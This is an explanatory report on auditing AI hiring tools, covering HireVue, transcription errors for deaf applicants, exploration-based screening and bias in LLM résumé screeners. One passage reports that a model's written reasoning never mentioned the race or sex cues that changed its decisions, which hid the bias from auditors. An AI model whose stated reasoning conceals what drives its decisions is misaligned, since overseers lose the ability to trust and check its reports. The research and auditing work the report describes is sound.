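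ORCAA described the one use case it examined as "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall", but HireVue's press release called it "a representative use case". Brookings concluded that HireVue had misrepresented the audit, which didn't test the company's data or models. HireVue could reply that the assessment was representative of its ready-made products, which is closer to the wording of its blog post about the audit, *Industry leadership*. But in 2025 HireVue was still citing the audit as "a detailed analysis of our AI technology and algorithms", without mentioning that ORCAA had examined a single use case five years earlier.

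### Evidence that the scores predict performance

The best evidence for HireVue's scores comes from *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a study by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue. The researchers built text-only models to score 15 competencies and compared applicants' or employees' scores with their job performance at five US employers. For example, one employer supplied customer satisfaction ratings for call-center staff, and another had supervisors rate maintenance workers after three months.

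Across 1,124 people, the scores correlated with performance at 0.24 on average, ranging from 0.20 to 0.27 by employer. Earlier research on structured interviews scored by people found an average of 0.32. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and an employer accepts the top-scoring half of applicants, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58 of every 100 people it accepts will be above-average performers, compared with 60 at 0.32 and 50 if it chose at random. The model is therefore useful but slightly worse than trained interviewers, although the two correlations come from different applicants and jobs.

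The scores were also fairly stable. When people reapplied, on average six weeks later, their two scores for the same competency correlated at 0.72, even though they could give a completely different answer.

Differences between groups were small. For sex, race and age, the largest disadvantage in the main sample was 0.14 standard deviations, and most gaps were much smaller. With a gap of 0.14, if 50 percent of the higher-scoring group passed, about 44 percent of the other group would, for an impact ratio of 0.89. At a stricter cut-off that passed 10 percent of the higher-scoring group, the ratio would be 0.78.

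The researchers kept the gaps small by penalizing differences between groups while fitting the models. A stronger penalty reduces the gaps but also makes the model less accurate, so two psychologists chose how strong to make it. For much of the data, employers hadn't supplied applicants' race, sex or age, so the researchers used another model to guess them from still frames of the videos. This means HireVue still analyzed faces, but to check the scores for bias. The guesses about race were 87 percent accurate. Mislabeling people makes groups look more alike, so the real gaps may be somewhat larger.

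Disability wasn't among the groups they compared. The penalty can reduce a gap only between groups the developer has labeled, and a still image doesn't show whether someone is deaf.

### Speech recognition from another supplier

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong word, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number the person actually spoke. If an applicant says "I stayed calm and fixed the problem" and the transcript reads "I stayed home and fixed the problem", the rate is 1/7, or 14 percent. It would also be 14 percent if the software had written "a problem", which would hardly matter.

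HireVue tested Rev.ai's transcription against competitors, including Amazon's service, before buying it. Rev.ai's error rate for US English averaged under 10 percent, compared with 15 to 25 percent for the others and an estimated 5 to 10 percent for human transcribers. Across white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, its rates ranged from 7 to 10 percent. HireVue also compared native and non-native speakers, but published only that Rev.ai did better than the alternatives. It gave no rate for deaf people or people with speech impairments, although it lists candidates with "atypical speech" among those its product might affect.

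An average error rate can easily hide a much higher rate in a group this small. If the rate is 8 percent for 990 hearing applicants and 50 percent for 10 deaf applicants, the overall rate is 8.4 percent, assuming they all speak for the same length of time.

Transcription errors don't necessarily change interview scores. In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) transcribed two samples of mock video interviews (1,014 and 414) in five ways, one human and four automatic, then trained and tested scoring models on each set of transcripts. The commercial services were significantly less accurate for some groups in nearly all comparisons by race, sex and whether English was the person's second language. But this did not meaningfully change the gaps between groups' average scores, or how well the scores matched the original ratings for each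 group.

This is good evidence that moderate differences in transcription do little harm. In the study by Liff and colleagues, applicants spoke for about 105 seconds per answer, or roughly 260 words at a normal pace. With an error rate of 8 percent, about 21 of those words would be wrong, and a model could still extract most of the answer's meaning.

At a 50 percent error rate, about 130 words would be wrong. Deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers had roughly that rate in a 2024 study by Robin Zhao and colleagues, which ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) cites. Several speech recognition systems did about ten times worse for these speakers than for others. The complaint gives no figure for Rev.ai, which may do better, and Hickman and colleagues did not compare deaf speakers with others. HireVue's check for insufficient content might not catch these errors, because a transcript full of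 wrong words can still be long enough to score.

Buying the transcription software also divides the responsibility. Rev.ai makes the software, HireVue decides whether it is accurate enough, and the employer decides whether to give an applicant an accommodation, which HireVue describes as outside its control. HireVue can measure Rev.ai's errors but probably can't correct them itself. When Rev.ai releases a new version, someone has to check that the scoring model still works with the new transcripts. HireVue says it repeats its full set of checks after every update to its technology.

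### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed its complaint in March 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who speaks with a deaf accent. She had worked seasonally since 2019 for Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and had earned bonuses every year.

According to the complaint, she had already lost points at work because of speech recognition errors. Intuit used software to measure how closely staff followed a script on customer calls. The software transcribed her speech incorrectly and recorded her as departing from the script. Her supervisors told her nothing could be done about the measurement, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

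In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, and Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions. She asked for a human captioner to help her follow the spoken instructions and questions. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and relied on less accurate captions from her web browser. Intuit rejected her, and feedback she received later advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening."

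Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint rests on a mistaken assumption, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. No outcome of the case appears to be public.

If Friedman is right, no model scored D.K., so transcript errors can't have led to a low automated score. His account is plausible, since most of HireVue's customers had recruiters review the videos in 2021. But his reply doesn't address the missing subtitles, which could have harmed D.K. whether a person or a model judged her answers. The companies' records should show whether a model scored her, what any transcript contained and who wrote the feedback. D.K. had asked Intuit for her personnel file but, according to the ACLU, received only a few documents.

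HireVue now tells applicants before an AI-scored assessment that a model will evaluate them, and lets them ask for a recruiter to rate their answers instead. That option could protect a deaf applicant who knows that transcription might fail. Publishing error rates for deaf speakers would make the choice much easier.

### A group too small to move the ratios

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women take a video interview. The tool rejects twenty deaf women because it can't transcribe their speech, and it passes half of everyone else. That means 2,500 men and 2,490 women pass, so the impact ratio for women is 0.996. The tool would have to reject 1,000 women this way to bring the ratio down to 0.8.

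Results by race would barely change either, unless nearly all the deaf applicants belonged to one small racial group. New York's required audits don't cover disability. Even if they did, auditors could omit the impact ratio for these 20 people, because the rules allow that for any group below 2 percent of the data.

An audit of outcomes alone could detect the harm poor transcription does to deaf applicants if it had the right data. If 20 deaf applicants each had an ordinary 50 percent chance of passing, the probability that all of them would fail is about one in a million. But if poor transcription only reduced their chance to 30 percent, six of them might pass, and a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The auditor also has to know which applicants are deaf, and US law generally prevents employers from asking applicants about disabilities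 before making a job offer.

A pipeline review can test the transcription software without that information. The vendor could pay 20 deaf people to answer its interview questions, have a person transcribe the recordings and count the software's errors. It could then score the human and automatic transcripts of the same answers, much as Hickman and colleagues did for other groups. If the automatic transcripts consistently score lower, the vendor knows the transcription software is responsible and can send such answers to a human reviewer. The test wouldn't show how many deaf applicants the tool had already rejected, and speech varies so much that a sample of 20 might miss some problems.

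For some tools, a reviewer could notice a risk to disabled applicants by reading the questions. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a test from the vendor Criteria Corporation in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU argues that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. A psychologist could compare the tests without knowing who had passed.

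## One employer's résumés under different training designs

Pymetrics and HireVue each chose one way to build their models, and outsiders could study only the results. For *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), Li, Raymond and Bergman obtained one large US company's application records and compared several designs on the same applicants. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters decided whom to interview without meeting any applicants, and rejected about 95 percent of them. Roughly one interview in ten led to a hire.

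### How the models chose applicants

Li and colleagues built two main models that predicted the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. They trained the models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used each model to select from the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019. Each model could select as many applicants per month as the recruiters had interviewed.

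The supervised model worked the way most commercial hiring algorithms seem to. It began as a logistic regression, fitted to the 2,617 people whom recruiters had interviewed in the first two years, that related the company's hiring decisions to applicants' education, work history, race, sex and other features. The model then scored new applicants in batches of 100 and picked those with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Their results were added to the training data, and the model was refitted. It was only moderately accurate. Given one interviewee the company hired and one it didn't, it ranked the hired one higher 64 percent of the time.

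The exploration model made the same kind of prediction but added a bonus for unfamiliar applicants:

score = p + 1.96 × B,

where p is the predicted chance of a hire and B measures how unusual the applicant's features are compared with the training data. Suppose an economics graduate has a p of 0.12 and a B of 0.02, and a philosophy graduate has a p of 0.10 and a B of 0.05. The supervised model prefers the economist. The exploration model gives them scores of about 0.16 and 0.20, so it prefers the philosopher. As the company interviews more philosophy graduates, B shrinks. Once it reaches 0.02, a philosopher whose p is still 0.10 scores only 0.14 and loses to the economist.

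The idea comes from a mathematical problem about slot machines. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never find out that another one pays better.

### Whom each design would have interviewed

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 percent of applicants. The table shows how they fared under the recruiters, both models, and a version of the exploration model without race or sex as inputs. The impact ratios are calculated from each group's share of applicants and of interviewees.

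| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploration model | Exploration model without race or sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% | 14.1% |
| Share of interviewees the company would hire | 10% | about 32% | about 27% | Slightly lower than 27% |
| Impact ratio, Black and Hispanic applicants | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Impact ratio, Asian applicants | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
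| Impact ratio, white applicants | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The supervised model more than halved the share of selected candidates who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploration model more than doubled it. Both models had much higher estimated hiring rates than the recruiters and picked somewhat more women.

An outcome-only audit would have easily flagged the supervised model. But the company wouldn't have learned from the ratio of 0.22 that it could use the same records to train a possible less discriminatory alternative, with a similar hiring rate and far more Black and Hispanic interviewees.

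The exploration model also has problems, which Li and colleagues play down when they describe a gain in both quality and diversity. Asian applicants were only 40 percent as likely to get an interview as Black and Hispanic applicants. Asian applicants were common in the training data, so being Asian lowered an applicant's bonus. A US employer that scored people this way would risk a disparate treatment claim, because race is an input to the score. The version without race or sex avoids that problem and still interviews more Black and Hispanic people than the recruiters did, although white applicants' ratio falls below four-fifths. These ratios pool several kinds of job, so they could hide larger gaps in some kinds.

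### Outcomes that nobody observed

The hiring rates in the table are less certain than the demographic shares. The researchers knew the race and sex of everyone each model picked, but they knew whether the company would hire someone only if a recruiter had interviewed that person. This is the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes are known. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail, since a court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases them.

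In hiring, the problem occurs twice. The company learns whether it would hire an applicant only if it interviews them, and how well they perform only if it hires them. Selection rates don't have this problem, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves them out of its analysis.

Li and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes in three ways. The first used the people recruiters had interviewed, whose results were known, and ranked them by each model's score and by how strongly the recruiters' past choices favored similar applicants. The company hired 17 percent of the people whom the supervised model put in the top half but the recruiters' ranking put in the bottom half. It hired 7 percent of those whom the recruiters' ranking put in the top half but the model put in the bottom half. The exploration model outperformed the recruiters' ranking by a similar margin.

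This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, who may have been good at rejecting hopeless applicants before the interview. The researchers therefore estimated results for everyone a model picked, by giving extra weight to similar people whom recruiters had interviewed. Suppose a model picks 40 business graduates and 60 physics graduates. Recruiters interviewed 10 of these business graduates, and the company hired 1. They interviewed 20 of the physicists, and it hired 6. Each business graduate with a known result then stands for four people and each physicist for three, so the estimate is

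(4 × 1 + 3 × 6) / 100 = 22 percent.

The calculation assumes that the 40 physicists who were not interviewed were as good as the 20 who were. If recruiters had noticed something that is not in the records, and only 10 percent of the 40 would have been hired, the true figure would be 14 percent.

The researchers could check this assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could see hidden quality, the applicants whom strict recruiters chose to interview should have done better than those whom lenient recruiters chose, but they did not. This is good evidence about recruiters in general, but weaker evidence about the unusual applicants the exploration model favored, because few of them had interviews and recruiters may have judged them differently.

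*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections often fail even when the records omit nothing. For example, if recruiters always reject a certain kind of applicant, there are no interviewed applicants of that kind to give extra weight to. Li and colleagues found that everyone their models picked had some estimated chance of an interview, so this extreme case didn't arise.

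The third method used borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired an estimated 8.5 percent of those with high exploration scores and 6.3 percent of those with low ones. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than its margin of error.

Together, these results make it likely that both models would have beaten the recruiters, but the claim that they would have nearly tripled the hiring rate depends mostly on the reweighting. A live trial would be more convincing. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes one in which a company randomly let an algorithm override its human screeners when choosing candidates for software engineering jobs.

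### When the target undercounts good people

*Hiring as Exploration* defines a good applicant as someone the company would hire, which depends on its interviewers' judgment. Black and Hispanic people made up about 9 percent of interviewees but under 5 percent of hires, and whether the interviewers were biased can't be determined from the records. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that the models improved decisions by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for just 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data. Exploration makes up for gaps in the training sample but doesn't correct the definition of a good applicant. If biased interviewers rejected the unfamiliar applicants the model picked, it would learn to stop picking them.

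An outcome-only audit can flag a model that copies biased ratings, but the vendor may then pass the audit without correcting the ratings. Groups A and B each have 100 employees, 40 of them strong. Supervisors label all 40 strong employees in A as top performers, but only 28 of the 40 in B. A model that reproduces these labels selects 40 people from A and 28 from B, for an impact ratio of 0.7. The vendor's validation report still shows 100 percent accuracy, because accuracy is measured against the same labels.

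Now the vendor adjusts the model until it selects 32 people from B. The ratio is 0.8, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the supervisors' labels haven't changed. Whether the adjustment helps depends on who the four extra people are.

| | Reproduces the labels | Adds 4 people from B at random | Adds 4 overlooked strong people from B | Identifies everyone who is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
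| Selected from A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Selected from B | 28 | 32 | 32 | 40 |
| Impact ratio | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy against the labels | 100% | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| Accuracy against real performance | 94% | About 93% | 96% | 100% |

The vendor can't use the labels to find the 12 overlooked people, because those 12 have the same label as the 60 weaker employees in B. Even if all four additions are strong, the model misses eight strong people. A vendor that ranks these models by their accuracy against the labels would put the perfect one last.

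*"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2021) examines about 30,000 management-track employees at a large retail chain. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower ratings for "potential", and they later outperformed men with the same potential ratings. According to Somers's summary for MIT Sloan, women's potential ratings were 8.3 percent lower than men's, and women were 14 percent less likely to be promoted. A vendor could train a model on either rating from the same personnel files and call it job performance, and the two models might favor opposite sexes.

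Some ratings can easily be made less biased by changing the scale. In experiments described in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, people's biases affected their ratings of workers less when they chose between thumbs up and thumbs down than when they used a five-star scale.

### Changing what the model learns from

The best-known test of changing an algorithm's prediction target comes from health care. A widely used US algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, report that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

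Employers rarely have a convenient replacement for a biased target. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) kept the biased target but changed the features. They used 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated those scores as the truth, then created biased versions by adding b points on average to men's scores and subtracting b points from women's.

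The standard model, like HireVue's, used numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The researchers left out explicit data on sex, but the numbers still differed enough to separate men's applications from women's almost perfectly. Even after they removed names, pronouns and similar clues, another model correctly identified which of two applications came from a man 81 percent of the time.

To measure the bias, they presented the same application as a man's and as a woman's. In this experiment, the man's advantage in points is

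−0.67 + 2b × 0.912.

The 0.912 measures how much changing the presentation alters the model's estimate of whether the applicant is a man. If b is 1, the model scores the man's version about 1.2 points higher than the woman's. When the researchers raised b to 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20 percent, and the average true score of those selected fell.

The −0.67 means that the model favored women when the scores contained no added bias. Isley and colleagues think the model lacked some information that mattered for admission and was related to sex, so it used sex as a substitute. They suggest that a similar gap might explain why Amazon's abandoned résumé tool penalized the word "women's," though most people assume the tool learned this from biased hiring decisions. Selection rates could look the same under either explanation, but the company would need better labels if the decisions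 were biased and better features if information was missing.

The alternative model used only 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in calculus and the strength of recommendation letters, which a language model extracted from the documents. It showed almost no bias, and women's share of the top 20 percent stayed stable as b increased. It predicted the biased scores less accurately than the standard model but the true scores more accurately, as in the example of groups A and B.

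The experiment favors this model somewhat, because staff from the same program helped choose the measures and produced the scores treated as true. The added bias was also simple. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that a biased target could still make the model undervalue something women do more often, such as public service. But the result is a good reason to ask why each feature is in a model, since the bias got in through features that had no clear reason to be there.

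Changing the mix of people in the training data had a much smaller effect. Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, used interview transcripts and questionnaires from 2,501 applicants to a service company to predict whether the company had passed them to the next stage. The researchers duplicated the records of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or generated artificial ones, until every group in the training data had the same pass rate.

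Adding extra copies of successful people to the training data raised the most accurate model's impact ratio only from 0.715 to 0.747 for Black applicants and from 0.611 to 0.649 for Hispanic applicants. The copies change the number of successes in each group in the training data, but they don't change how the groups differ on the features the model uses to score new applicants.

Biased selection into the training data can lead a model to overrate the group that faced the bias, the opposite of what people expect. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) analyzes a case in which outcomes exist only for people a biased decision-maker accepted. If recruiters interview only exceptional Black applicants, those interviewees will do unusually well, and a model trained on their outcomes may overestimate how good Black applicants are on average.

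### When a repair costs accuracy

A repair usually makes a model somewhat less accurate if the target is sound and the repair removes useful information or prevents the model from choosing the people it rates highest. Removing race and sex from the exploration model slightly lowered its estimated hiring rate. Li and colleagues also tested a supervised model with quotas that matched each group's share of the applicants, which lowered its estimated hiring rate from 32 percent to about 10 percent.

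The researchers attribute the drop to timing. The quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic person each time, however strong or weak that batch was. This can't easily explain such a large drop, because only about a sixth of the places moved from one group to another. Even if the company would have hired none of the replacements, the hiring rate would still have been about 27 percent, assuming the people they replaced had an average chance of being hired. The quotas may also have changed which white and Asian applicants the model picked, or the estimate may be unreliable.

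If the target is biased, a repair can lower the accuracy that the vendor reports while raising the accuracy that matters to the employer. Isley and colleagues could measure both because they had added the bias themselves. An employer usually can't, so it needs a second measure of performance that doesn't depend on the same supervisors. Without one, even a small loss is hard to interpret. Balancing the training data in the service company's most accurate model reduced accuracy from 70.6 to 69.3 percent, but accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions, and Hickman and colleagues had no data on job performance. They point out that a model that copied those decisions perfectly couldn't reduce adverse impact at all.

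At first, exploration uses some of the company's interviews on people with a lower predicted chance of being hired. This is worthwhile only if the company can learn from those interviews, and it might learn very little if its training sample is large and varied and its pool of applicants is stable. When Li and colleagues simulated a steady improvement in one group's applicants during 2018, the exploration model detected it well before the supervised model did. When they simulated a decline instead, the exploration model quickly selected fewer people from that group, which a quota would have prevented. In the real data, neither model visibly learned anything over the 16 months, but by the end the applicants the two models selected had almost the same estimated chance of being hired.

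## Résumé screening with large language models

The best-known biased résumé screener is one that Amazon abandoned. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people who knew the project. Amazon could not be sure that fixing the biases it found would stop the tool from discriminating in other ways. Today's screeners work differently but have the same problem.

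### What Amazon's model learned

From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models to rate applicants from one to five stars, each model for a particular type of job and location. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, and used about 50,000 terms. Skills that most technical applicants listed, such as programming languages, had little effect on an applicant's score. Verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured", raised the score. The word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", lowered it, and so did a degree from either of two women's colleges.

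Amazon edited the models to ignore these terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. Amazon could not remove every word that men use slightly more often than women, and a model can infer gender from a combination of such words. Suppose half of all résumés come from men, and "executed" appears on 40 percent of men's résumés and 20 percent of women's. Guessing "man" when the word appears and "woman" when it doesn't will be right 60 percent of the time. With ten such verbs that occur independently, guessing "man" for anyone who uses at least three of them and "woman" for everyone else is right about 76 percent of the time.

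Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

### The parts of a current screener

An employer can now give a general-purpose language model a job description and a résumé and ask for a score, without needing ten years of résumés to train a model. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use models this way without adapting them, although reliable statistics are hard to find. The table shows a typical arrangement.

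| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it | What the employer or its auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Produces the judgment | An AI company | Only its answers, unless the company publishes the weights |
| Further training | Adapts the model to hiring | The screening vendor, if anyone | The training data and target, if the vendor agrees |
| Job description | Lists the requirements | The employer | All of it |
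| Prompt | Tells the model what to look for and how to answer | The vendor or the employer | All of it, unless the vendor hides some instructions |
| Résumé parser | Turns the file into text | The vendor | The extracted text, alongside the original file |
| Ranking | Turns answers into an order or a cut-off | The vendor and the employer | Scores, order and cut-off |
| Recruiter | Decides whom to contact | The employer | Activity logs and interviews |

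According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, screening systems in use still rely on keyword searches and fixed filters alongside newer models. Pin, which sells recruiting software, found that recruiters filtered by the prestige of a candidate's employer in 70.7 percent of more than 37,000 searches on its platform. If a filter removes a candidate, the language model never receives their résumé, so testing the model can't show that the candidate was excluded.

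### Why early name-swap experiments disagreed

In a name-swap experiment, researchers submit the same résumé under different names. Economists first ran these experiments on human employers. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan ran one on language models, with more than three million comparisons of résumés with jobs. According to Pin's summary, the models significantly preferred white-associated names in 85.1 percent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent.

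*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Veldanda and colleagues that detected no bias by race or sex. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites a 2024 study that found bias against men.

One likely reason is that the researchers tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. The screener ranks résumés by how closely their numbers match those of the job description:

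similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a is the list for the résumé and b the list for the job. Nobody asks the model whether the applicant is qualified, and a name changes the list just as any other word does. The studies that found little bias, or bias in the other direction, mostly asked a chat model for a decision. Developers give chat models further training in how to answer, which may include avoiding discriminatory answers.

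The 85.1 percent figure is a share of tests and doesn't measure the size of the gap. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of the size in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They ranked newly written résumés with three embedding models and selected the top tenth. Half of the selected candidates should have been white, but about 83 percent were white in the comparison with Black candidates, and between 61 and 77 percent were white in the comparisons with Asian and Hispanic candidates.

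That is a large effect, but names may not explain all of it. The résumés also listed student groups, and a Black candidate might belong to a "Black Student Union" while a white candidate belonged to a "Student Union". The extra word alone could have made a résumé less similar to the job description.

### Fourteen models, one test

Gao and colleagues asked 14 chat models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A second test compared men's and women's names.

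GPT-3.5-turbo passed only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means the model favored white or male names, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Model and release | Candidates passed | White minus Black | Men minus women | Pairs in which race of name changed the answer |
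|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that developers' later training caused it. That is plausible, but the study included only one older model and didn't test the cause.

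Most of these gaps would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The largest racial gap, from Llama-3.1-8B, corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which passed about 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, for a ratio of 0.79.

As the last column shows, changing the name changed GPT-5.4-mini's answer in 1,775 pairs, or about one in 14. The change helped the Black-named candidate in 904 of them and the white-named candidate in 871. These effects almost cancel out, leaving an overall gap near zero, so the ratios don't reflect how often a name changed the result. Testing pairs of white names as well would show how much of this is a reaction to race and how much is instability after any change to the text.

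GPT-oss-120b, another of the 14 models, passed 13 percent of candidates in the race test and 45 percent in the sex test, although the prompt was supposedly the same. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, so their results call for caution.

Castleman and colleagues tested how often nine models choose the better candidate. They used pairs of résumés written for 186 real job descriptions, in which one candidate met up to three more of the listed qualifications than the other. When the difference was a single qualification, GPT-5 chose the better candidate 83 or 90 percent of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini did so 50 or 59 percent of the time. Most errors were refusals to choose, which are less harmful if a person then reads both résumés. The models did somewhat worse on résumés adapted from real ones.

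When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, several favored Black candidates and women, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Gao and colleagues found preferences in the same direction in most later models. Both studies used models well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so an employer can't assume its current model behaves the same way.

### Adding a company description

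Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt while keeping the candidates the same. They used 111 real information technology résumés, with names that signaled race and sex, and tested four instructions telling the model not to discriminate. In a simple prompt, these instructions brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap that emerged favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

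The gaps remained about as large when the researchers deleted the phrases from Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds, even though those phrases had seemed an obvious explanation. The gaps also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction and the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

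Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. None of the model's reasoning mentioned either, so an auditor couldn't have detected the bias by reading it.

Removing names isn't enough to prevent this. Open models favored anonymized résumés that mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, over résumés that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. *Beyond the Name* (2026) cites a study in which models identified ethnicity from anonymized résumés almost perfectly, mainly from the languages applicants said they spoke. Employers can't always delete those languages, because a recruiter may need to know which ones an applicant speaks.

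Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the direction in which these lists differ, on average, between texts about Black and white people. They then adjusted every list v:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

where u is that direction, with a length of 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white candidates average 4 along this direction and Black candidates average 2, the adjustment gives everyone a 3 and leaves everything else unchanged. They did the same for sex. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

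This repair requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't make it. The evidence also comes from one occupation, and the prompts, though more realistic, generally had no detailed job description. Castleman and colleagues used full job descriptions and got similar results from three versions of their prompt, so some changes of wording are harmless, but neither study offers a way to predict which ones.

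### Models that prefer machine-written résumés

Applicants now use language models too. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this affects who passes screening. They had several models write a new opening summary for each of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common. A model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without reading the rest of the résumé.

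Xu and colleagues report a "self-preference bias" of 67 to 82 percent for the larger models, after adjusting for measurable features of the writing. The bias is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one, so a bias of 82 percent means that GPT-4o would choose its own about 91 times in 100. In a smaller check, 18 people rated the summaries, and models often chose their own even when the raters preferred the human version.

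The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten résumés. Résumés with the model's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name, since GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 70 percent of the time. It may favor a style that several models share. Some of the advantage in the simulation may also reflect better writing, because only the candidates' backgrounds were held constant, not the quality of the text. The human summaries ranged from 3 words to more than 1,200, while the models were told to write summaries of moderate length.

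Two simple remedies helped: telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, and taking a majority vote between it and two much smaller models that had little or no such preference. The table shows how often the model, or the vote, would choose the evaluator's own summary over a human one, calculated from the published results.

| | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
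|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 81% | 65% | 80% |
| Majority vote | 65% | 62% | 65% |

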